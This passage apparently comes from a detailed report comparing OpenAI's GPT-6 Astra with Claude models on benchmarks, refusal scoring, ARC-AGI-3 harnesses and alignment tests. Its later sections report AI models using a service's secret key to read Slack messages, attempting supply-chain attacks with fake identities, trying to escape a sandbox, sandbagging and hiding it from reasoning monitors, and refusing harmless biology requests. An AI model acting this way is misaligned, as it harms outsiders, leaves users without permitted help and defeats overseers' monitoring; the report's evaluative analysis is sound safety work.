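Using Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.1 instead of OpenAI's would shrink Astra's lead from 5.3 points to 1.3. That comparison would be unfair to Astra, because a more lenient grader would probably raise its score too. OpenAI used the same grader, GPT-5.4, for every model, but GPT-5.4 may give higher scores to answers that resemble those of OpenAI's models. Neither company reports how Astra scores with a Claude model as grader, so the size of any such bias is unknown. The choice of questions may put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because OpenAI designed the benchmark to include many conversations that were difficult for its own recent models.

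The penalty for long answers has a larger effect than the grader. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the grading criteria without being more useful. Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.1 before the penalty and 62.1% after it. The 12.1-point loss implies an average answer length of about 6,100 characters (2,000 + 500 × 12.1/1.47). Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters.

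Before the adjustment, Astra scored 68.2%, according to figures OpenAI corrected on 22 September, which is six points below Fable 5.1's unadjusted score. If Anthropic's grader is about four points more lenient, as the table suggests for Fable 5.1, about two points of that gap remain. Astra's lead on this test therefore depends on the judgement that shorter answers are better. Many doctors may agree with that judgement, and Anthropic also used the adjusted score in its summary of results.

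### What happens when a model refuses

In both companies' HealthBench runs, Opus 5 answered the questions that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked. This gave Fable 5.1 a higher score than it would have received if those questions had counted as zero. The score may still be lower than if Fable 5.1 had answered them itself, because Opus 5 did worse than Fable 5 on this test. Neither company said how many questions were blocked.

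The way refusals are handled can change a model's score a lot. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 60 and answers the other 40, getting 30 right. Suppose also that a second model would get half of the refused questions right.

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 30/100 | 30% |
| Leave them out of the total | 30/40 | 75% |
| Let the second model answer | (30 + 30)/100 | 60% |
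| Count them as right | (30 + 60)/100 | 90% |

A rival that answers everything and gets 65 right would win under the first and third methods and lose under the second and fourth.

Counting refusals as wrong measures how useful a model is to someone who gets no other answer. Leaving them out measures how well the model does on the questions it answers, which may be easier than the ones it refuses. Using a fallback measures the company's service as a whole, because the second model answers some of the questions. Safety testers count refusals as right to estimate the most that a model could know about a dangerous subject, but that score isn't useful to a buyer.

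OpenAI's table includes scores from two of these methods. On AutomationBench, the test of office work, Fable 5 scored 17.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Anthropic says that Fable 5 got zero whenever its safeguards intervened, while Fable 5.1 could pass the blocked work to another model. Part of the 14-point improvement therefore comes from the treatment of refusals. Fable 5's zeros for blocked work also exaggerate Astra's lead over it in ability. OpenAI's AutomationBench row has no footnote about this difference in scoring.

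Fable 5.1 also normally works with fallback. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, Opus 4.8 takes over requests that the filters flag as security-related, and Opus 5 handles blocked biology requests. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* therefore labels its entries "with fallback". That label is right for a product comparison, but the amount of fallback varies widely. In Toolathlon, another test of office tasks, a second model did some or all of the work in only 11 of 324 attempts. The filters ended four more attempts, and counting them as failures, as Anthropic did, lowered the score by at most 1.2 points. When Anthropic tested teams of agents on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, Opus 5 took at least one turn in 72% of attempts but under 1% of all turns.

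### The missing life-science scores

OpenAI left the Fable models out of LifeSciBench, GeneBench Pro and MedChemBench, which was more favorable to Anthropic than counting their refusals as wrong. OpenAI could have claimed easy wins by scoring them that way. A model that refuses more than half of LifeSciBench couldn't then score above 50%, and Astra scored 60.3%.

The two obvious alternatives also had problems. If OpenAI had allowed fallback, another model would have answered most of the questions, so the result would have revealed little about Fable. Testing Mythos 5.1, as Anthropic did in its own life-science tests, would have been more informative, but only vetted users have direct access to it, so OpenAI may have been unable to run it.

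A biologist choosing a model would want to know how often the Fable models refuse harmless questions, which the blanks don't show. OpenAI wrote that the models refuse "the majority" of questions, but it didn't give the number or separate the harmless questions from the risky ones. Anthropic admits that its filters block some harmless work. A laboratory that can't get vetted access might find Astra much more useful than Fable 5.1, even if Mythos 5.1 knows more biology.

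Astra also refuses some biology questions. OpenAI's system card includes a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, which OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% with refusals and evasive answers counted as right. These figures are consistent with 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Without the refused questions, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI wrote that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests.

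SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a similar pattern when it gave a safeguarded version of Astra a mix of harmful and harmless requests. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it accepted only 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. In the launch post, OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted Astra's refusals on the three life-science benchmarks, or whether Astra's filters were on. If OpenAI marked any refusals as wrong answers, the published scores understate Astra's knowledge, but if the filters were off, the scores overstate the performance a customer would get.

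### Mythos scores in the Fable columns

The two rows with Mythos scores in the Fable columns are ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find items on a screen. According to the last footnote, the 30.4% in the Fable 5.1 column for ExploitGym is a Mythos score. A customer using Fable 5.1 would get a much lower score. Anthropic says that its filters intervened consistently on every security test it tried and that Opus 4.8 then takes over, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't publish separate security scores for Fable 5.1.

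This substitution favours Claude. It also makes the comparison of ability fairer, because OpenAI tested Astra without the extra safeguards on the version it sells. The label is misleading as a description of a product, but OpenAI deserves credit for not using the refusals to inflate Astra's lead. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the substitution probably changes little, since finding a button in a screenshot should rarely trigger a filter for biology or hacking.

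Another ExploitGym footnote, by contrast, describes a condition that can only help Astra. OpenAI let Astra and Sol run past the benchmark's six-hour limit, while Anthropic reported results for limits of two and six hours. OpenAI said its models are fast enough for this to have little impact, and added in its system card that it capped how much text they could write instead of how long they could run. Astra's 12-point lead over Mythos equals about 104 of the 869 tasks, so successes after six hours would have to be very common to account for it. OpenAI could have removed the doubt by also publishing Astra's score at six hours.

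The two companies' tests may also have differed in how attempts were judged. Both used an AI judge to check that a model had attacked the intended flaw, and Anthropic had each model judge its own attempts. A more lenient judge would raise the score, but which company's judge was more lenient is unknown.

The system card also qualifies Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI gave full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeded completely. Anthropic's version of the same measure uses three attempts, which makes a high score harder to reach. OpenAI didn't specify which rule produced Opus 5's 70%.

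OpenAI also warned that the 100% may be too high because Astra could have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded with a different one it recalled. The newer test uses 20 recent Chrome flaws, which reduces this problem, but OpenAI published no Claude score for it.

OpenAI gave no conditions for Opus 5's 12.5% on SRE-Bench, which involves working out what a compiled program does. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5.1 block searches for security flaws in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders. If Opus 5 ran with similar filters, some of its failures may have been refusals. Astra's 75.5-point lead, its largest over any Claude model in OpenAI's tables, would then partly reflect differences in how strict the two companies' safeguards are.

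### The Astra that OpenAI sells

Most customers can't use the abilities behind Astra's security scores. OpenAI reports that with standard access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an attack. Daybreak Blue, the access level for vetted defenders, raised this to 92%. For simulated attacks on an organisation's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced security work.

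An ordinary customer who wants this kind of work therefore gets a refusal from Astra, or an answer from Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1. OpenAI's security table is a reasonable guide to what the underlying models can do, but it doesn't help that customer choose between Astra and Fable 5.1. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their strongest security configurations for vetted users, so what businesses can buy off the shelf is "a step behind" what the companies know their models can do.

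The difference between the tested and sold versions could matter outside security too. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its API, and noted that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. It added a monitor to Astra that watches for unauthorised actions and can stop a task. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but the launch post doesn't say whether they were on during the coding and office tests. Anthropic, by contrast, says it left Fable 5.1's filters on for several benchmarks, including OSWorld and HealthBench Professional.

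Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives some idea of how much safeguards can lower a score. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, and Mythos 5.1 scored about five points higher. The gap is about two standard errors, so it's probably not just chance. Astra scored about two points above Fable 5.1 and three below Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is the right comparison if OpenAI tested Astra with the safeguards that customers get, but Mythos 5.1 is the closer match if it tested Astra without them.

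## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups

The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two setups and published both scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Outsiders can therefore see how much the setup changed the result, whereas they can only estimate the effects of most conditions in OpenAI's footnotes. OpenAI's table lists the 99.9% score beside 30.2% for Opus 5 and has blanks for both Fable models.

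### The games and the scoring

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that ARC Prize designed to be unlike existing games and unlike one another. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned earlier.

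The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models and keeps another 55 for its prize competition. Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% both come from the semi-private set. Those games pass through the developer's servers during a test, so ARC Prize requires the developer to agree not to keep the data.

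The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. A model's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline and a is the number of moves the model took. Taking twice as many moves as the baseline earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. A model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

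A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching people on some levels and failing the others, so Astra's score is not the share of games it solved. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set.

ARC Prize is a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. It accepts donations from AI companies, but its testing policy gives sponsors no privileged access to the hidden games and no influence over what it tests or publishes. Astra's results are therefore better evidence than a score from OpenAI's internal tests. However, they come from single runs, because ARC Prize doesn't average over several.

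### What the model can remember between moves

A language model doesn't retain earlier requests, so the harness has to send it everything it needs for each move. The two setups, which ARC Prize calls the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, differ in what they send.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI described how it handled memory in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a post from July. A move goes like this:

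1. The harness sends the model the current grid as text, along with earlier grids, moves and replies. A short standing instruction tells the model to win and warns it that only its reply will carry over to the next turn.
2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply with its chosen action and any notes it wants to keep.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the history.
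4. The harness throws away the private reasoning. On the next move, the model can read its notes but not the thinking that led to them.
5. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

A grid has 4,096 cells. Even at one character per cell, the model can see at most about 42 past grids, and some games run far longer. One of the notes ARC Prize published from Astra's games is from frame 708.

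Good notes are therefore essential under the Standard harness. Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's own memory features. Astra has two. It keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, in a form ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, compaction replaces the older part with a summary instead of deleting it. Neither feature contains information about the games. ARC Prize's policy is also to leave tools such as code execution off unless it declares otherwise.

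OpenAI had already tried these two features on Sol in July. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. With OpenAI's version, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI said Sol improved because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move and was better at sticking to a strategy.

### Astra's results at each effort level

ARC Prize ran Astra at all six effort settings in both setups:

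| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort barely affects Astra's score with the adapter. Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to none, 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness. The difference between 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max is small enough to be chance, since each is a single run. OpenAI's table uses the higher figure, though a draft it sent to the press had 98.6%.

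Under the Standard harness, more reasoning effort usually raises scores a lot, but Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. With private reasoning switched off, the model may work things out in its reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may do some of that work in private reasoning and then lose it.

The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Within each setup, the highest effort level cost the least, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request with a long history attached. ARC Prize found that on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

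All 12 runs cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity in action efficiency, which measures the number of moves, not time or money. At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize gave no equivalent figures for the Standard harness.

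ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to solve the games. The finding suggests that Astra lost most of the 37 points it missed under the Standard harness because it left levels unfinished, not because it wasted moves on the levels it finished.

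### The gap between Astra and Opus 5

ARC Prize's testing policy implies that the 30.2% for Opus 5 in OpenAI's table is a Standard-harness score. The figure matches the one in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page from 24 July that doesn't name a harness because ARC Prize hadn't yet begun reporting two. But in a paper published in April, ARC Prize had committed to using the same instruction for every model on its official leaderboard, without tools or special harnesses. It also said its official scores used a standardised approach without provider-specific settings, in response to the experiment with Sol that OpenAI published five days after the Opus 5 result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

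OpenAI's table therefore compares Astra running with OpenAI's memory features to Opus 5 running without Anthropic's. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 32.5 points instead of 69.7.

That lead is still large and unlikely to be luck. With 55 games, the standard error of the gap is at most about nine points, so Astra is ahead by at least three and a half standard errors.

The effort settings also differ. Astra scored 62.7% at max effort, but ARC Prize had little time to test Opus 5 and ran it only at high effort, where it scored 30.2%. Opus 5 might well have scored higher at max. At high effort Astra scored 54.8%, which cuts its lead to 24.6 points. This comparison isn't exact either, because "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at both companies.

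The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older programming interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If Opus 5 benefited from such features and Astra lacked them in its Standard run, Astra's lead would be larger than 32.5 points under equal conditions.

OpenAI had no official scores to enter in the blank cells for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to late November, has no ARC-AGI-3 score for either model. Leaving out Fable 5 probably didn't make Astra look better, since Opus 5's record also put Opus 5 ahead of Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Fable 5.1 came out more than a month after that article and has no official result, so this benchmark can't be used to determine whether Astra was better than Anthropic's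 leading model at the time.

### Opus 5 in other harnesses

Opus 5 has also done far better with a harness built by Nvidia. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published on 6 September, mentions that this harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The claim originally comes from Nvidia's post about AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up software for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting record of what the agent has learned, and a supervisor program steps in when the agent gets stuck. With Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves and scored 100%.

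But NVIDIA used the 25 public games, whereas the 30.2% comes from the semi-private set. NVIDIA says so in its post, and adds that the difference between the two scores doesn't directly measure what AVO contributes. The Next Web left out both points.

The choice of games matters because developers can study the public ones. ARC Prize warns in its paper that results on the public games are not a valid measure of progress towards general intelligence. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. It also found that a harness can help a lot on one game and not at all on another. With a harness from Duke University, the older Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but stayed at 0% on another.

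This criticism applies less to a simpler experiment by the developer Jeremy Berman. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that Berman gave Opus 5 little more than Anthropic's Claude Code, with a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. The setup included no code written for ARC-AGI-3 and no elaborate prompt. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games in a single pass, for a total of $540. It wrote 269 small programs along the way, including some to read the grid, search for solutions and, in nine games, simulate the game.

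Berman then ran the same setup with Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Sol scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many moves. In seven of its 25 sessions, it also tried to escape the sandbox to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did.

These results are evidence that Opus 5's 30.2% is a poor measure of what it can do with a good memory and a computer. They don't show that it would have matched Astra's 99.9%, because Opus 5 played different games in Berman's test and could write and run code, which Astra could not do in either of ARC Prize's two setups.

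ARC Prize separately tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a research harness that allows code. In one maze game with moving guards, Astra started with a program for finding its way, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code or take notes. ARC Prize reported no sign that Astra tried to escape the sandbox.

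### Later Claude models with both setups

A proper adapter comparison needs a score from a Claude model using Anthropic's own memory features. No such score existed in September, but there is one for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. ARC Prize's list gives Fable 5.2 97.72% without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal's (2026) report for the technology site Paktechstan, gives it 81.2% under the Standard harness, so the 97.72% must come from the adapter. Faisal's separate figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon support this, since its adapter score matches the one on ARC Prize's list.

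| Model | Standard | Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2 | – | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8 | 97.5 | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2 | 97.7 | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3 | 100.0 | 29.7 |

For the November models, which company leads depends on the test setup. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 10.9 points under the Standard harness but trails it by 2.3 points with the adapter. The adapter gap is small because both models score close to the maximum, so the Standard harness now separates them better.

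These scores can't be applied to the September comparison because Fable 5.2 is newer than the models in OpenAI's table. It beats the original Astra by 18.5 points under the Standard harness, so Anthropic's models had clearly improved a great deal since Opus 5. But the scores do show that a Claude model can also gain from the adapter, and that a comparison that gives it to only one side is unreliable.

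### Which setup is fairer

OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use its models. It trains them to reason privately and keep that reasoning as a task goes on, and it runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. Any developer can switch on the same two features. A test that discards the reasoning after every move therefore measures Astra in a configuration that a sensible customer would avoid. OpenAI also says it had previously traced a low score on a public benchmark to a harness that dropped reasoning.

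The comparison with humans also supports OpenAI's case. People who play these games remember why they made their last move, so a model that has to reconstruct its reasoning from notes has a disadvantage that ARC Prize's human testers didn't have.

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness makes scores from different companies comparable because every model uses the same interface. If each company supplies its own memory system, a higher score may reflect a better memory system rather than a better model. The Standard harness provides all the information a player needs to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with that.

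The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Chollet said in July that he objected only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. According to The Decoder, he accepted general settings that are open to all users, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", but acknowledged that they raise "a potential parity issue" between companies. ARC Prize's April paper had predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harness research into their APIs, as they have with retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both setups.

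The same interface also disadvantages some models more than others. The Standard harness lowers Gemini 4 Argon's score by almost 48 points and Fable 5.2's by only about 17. Some of that difference may come from how well each model writes notes, which is a real ability, and some from how much its developer trained it to rely on private reasoning.

The adapter is the more useful test for a developer choosing a product, because it's closer to what the developer would build, but the Standard harness is better for comparing how well models handle identical information. Neither argument supports the 69.7-point gap in OpenAI's table. In July, OpenAI advised people comparing models to rely on tests with retained reasoning and compaction, but Opus 5's 30.2% doesn't come from such a test.

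### How the press reported the score

ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, and some reporters used them straight away. Buntz (2026) led with the lower figure in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, an article in the trade publication R&D World. Many others compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored under the Standard harness.

The Next Web was among them, and acknowledged in a 6 September article that its launch coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the harness, and that its follow-up on OpenAI's AGI claim had described human parity on the same basis. The article gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison and called that "an enormous jump".

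Its headline, though, goes too far in the other direction by attributing the score to a harness and "not the model". With the harness held constant, Astra beat Sol by 54.9 points, more than the 37.2 points Astra gained from the adapter. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two features. Astra needed the adapter to reach 99.9%, but an earlier OpenAI model couldn't have reached that score with it.

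The article also treats the 99.9% as the basis for OpenAI's declaration of an "AGI era". ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark's games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win, unlike most problems people face at work. In early 2027, ARC Prize hopes to release its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test whether models can come up with new ideas.

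## The claim to be the most aligned model

OpenAI claimed that Astra is the world's most aligned model, but it had no outside result for alignment comparable to the ARC-AGI-3 result, which came from ARC Prize's own run. Only one of the six rows in OpenAI's alignment table compared Astra with Claude, and that row used OpenAI's own test.

OpenAI reported that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol but that its written reasoning is harder to monitor, which could make it harder for an overseer to notice when Astra does misbehave. OpenAI gave much less evidence on how Astra compares with Claude.

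### The one test that includes Claude

The test has a model operate a computer and counts the misaligned outcomes, meaning harmful results that the user didn't intend. OpenAI's system card describes a test that seems closely related, in which the model works in email, messaging, sales and project management software. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions are complicated, but each task can be finished safely. Failures include spending money without authorisation, leaking data and sending unapproved messages.

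| Model | Misaligned outcomes, protections off | With Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |

Fable 5.1 failed about four times as often as Astra. All three Claude models did better than Sol, so Anthropic led on OpenAI's own test until OpenAI released Astra. That makes it less likely that OpenAI designed the test to make Claude look bad.

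OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably far higher than in everyday use. It ran every model in the same generic harness, built on the computer-use tools that each company offers developers. It also switched off two protections that its customers normally get: Auto-review, in which a second model blocks unsafe commands, and a policy on when the model should ask for confirmation. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the companies' own safeguards and computer tools still differed.

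Testing with the protections off is a reasonable way to compare the models themselves, but it exaggerates the difference a customer would notice. Auto-review cut Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. If a similar protection cut Fable 5.1's rate in the same proportion as Sol's, Fable's rate would fall to about 1.9%, close to Astra's 1.8%. That is only a rough guess, because OpenAI published no Claude score with protections on.

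OpenAI's launch post doesn't give the number of tasks. If each model tried each task once, the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 would be two standard errors with about 90 tasks. The related test in the system card is probably larger, since one of its rates is 0.2%, which requires at least 400 runs. Astra's rate on that test was 3.4% and Sol's was 18.8%, but the results include no Claude model.

The choice of tasks is a bigger concern than their number. OpenAI doesn't explain whose failures guided the selection. If it picked tasks on which Sol had failed, Sol's 22.0% is inflated, and Claude's rates are probably inflated less. If OpenAI also trained Astra on similar situations, Astra would have an advantage over Claude. OpenAI says it built two of its other alignment tests after Astra's training, but doesn't say this about the workplace test.

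The launch post also doesn't identify who or what judged the outcomes, or give the number of tasks each model completed. The number completed matters because a model that stops at the first sign of trouble would cause few bad outcomes but wouldn't be much use. These gaps make a single internal score a weak basis for a claim about every model in the world, though they aren't evidence that Fable 5.1 is safer.

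### OpenAI's evidence that Astra is safer than Sol

The other five alignment rows and the system card support the narrower claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The table below includes one result from Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-review denial | Retrying or getting around a blocked action | 0% | 5% |
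| Respecting warnings | Working around a barrier such as "access denied" | 19% | 64% |
| ExploitGym honeypot | Attacking a planted system outside the assigned target | 0% | 55.4% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left by other agents | 0% | 52% |
| Apollo's labelling task | Falsifying data | 0.17% | 36% |
| Simulated work at OpenAI | Serious actions that a user would strongly object to | 0.063% | 0.135% |

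The test closest to ordinary use simulated work at OpenAI. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks by its employees, had each model write the next turn, and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra got 34 serious flags and Sol got 73, a gap too large to be explained by chance. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

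Astra may also have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. In Apollo's tests at maximum effort, it mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In the simulation of work at OpenAI, Astra showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded runs in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that expressed awareness can't explain the whole improvement, but suspicions that Astra never wrote down could still have contributed.

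### A British test with the opposite result

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Astra misbehaved more than Sol. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models would attack outsiders to solve difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. The instructions listed the networks that the model was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident.

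In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the target uses. Astra tried to deliver such code to an outside open-source project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which ran on fewer scenarios. In some runs, Astra created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated everything outside Astra, so no real project was at risk.

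OpenAI's honeypot test also measures whether a model will leave its assigned target when a hacking task is too hard, but in that test Astra never did and Sol did about half the time. The honeypot is a planted service close to the test, while the AISI scenarios involve other people's software on the internet. OpenAI put the honeypot result near the top of the launch post, but the AISI result suggests that Astra's good behaviour with the honeypot doesn't carry over reliably to other kinds of forbidden target.

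There are several reasons to discount the 29%:

- AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that are supposed to block such attacks.
- The instructions left some room for doubt. When AISI added that anything not listed was out of scope, unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios most likely to provoke them.
- AISI had chosen those ten scenarios because Astra had behaved badly in them. That has a limited effect on the overall rate, since they were a tenth of the 100 scenarios. Even if Astra had attacked in every one of those runs, its rate in the rest would be about 21%.
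- Astra may have attacked because it realised that nothing was real. Souly and colleagues think this explains some of the behaviour.

Some evidence counts against the last explanation. In an earlier round of AISI's testing, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic and reported a higher rate. If Astra had attacked only because the simulation was unconvincing, the rate should have fallen. But the two rounds may have differed in other ways, including in what counted as an attack.

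Astra was also more careful than Sol in that it asked its operator for permission in 82% of runs of the ten most provocative scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only possible reply was an automated message to use its best judgement, which Astra treated as permission in 44% of runs. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to.

A range of tests reasonably supports Altman's claim that Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model ever", but not for every kind of behaviour. For a customer who wants to run an agent unsupervised on a difficult security task, the AISI result matters more than OpenAI's averages.

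### How visible Astra's misbehaviour is

Developers look for misbehaviour partly by having another model, called a monitor, read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Monitorability is how well this works. OpenAI measures it with a score that combines the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches and the share of innocent behaviour it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything would score badly.

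Monitors that saw only the reasoning, or both reasoning and actions, did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra. OpenAI attributed most of the decline to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none.

Astra can also solve harder maths problems than Sol without written reasoning. AISI estimated that, under this condition, Astra has a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

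Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules as they reasoned, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. A model with this kind of control could also leave out evidence of misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested this by telling models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

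Other results were more reassuring. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the honeypot, a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. Astra also failed to hide its work on maths problems that it couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI therefore expects the risk to be mostly limited to tasks simple enough to do without written reasoning, though Astra can do far more of those tasks than Sol could.

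Lower visibility also weakens some of the evidence that Astra misbehaves less. In the simulation of work at OpenAI, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, so some of the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 could come from Astra writing down less that looks suspicious. This matters less for the workplace and honeypot tests, which measure what a model did.

### Whether Astra "sometimes tries to evade oversight"

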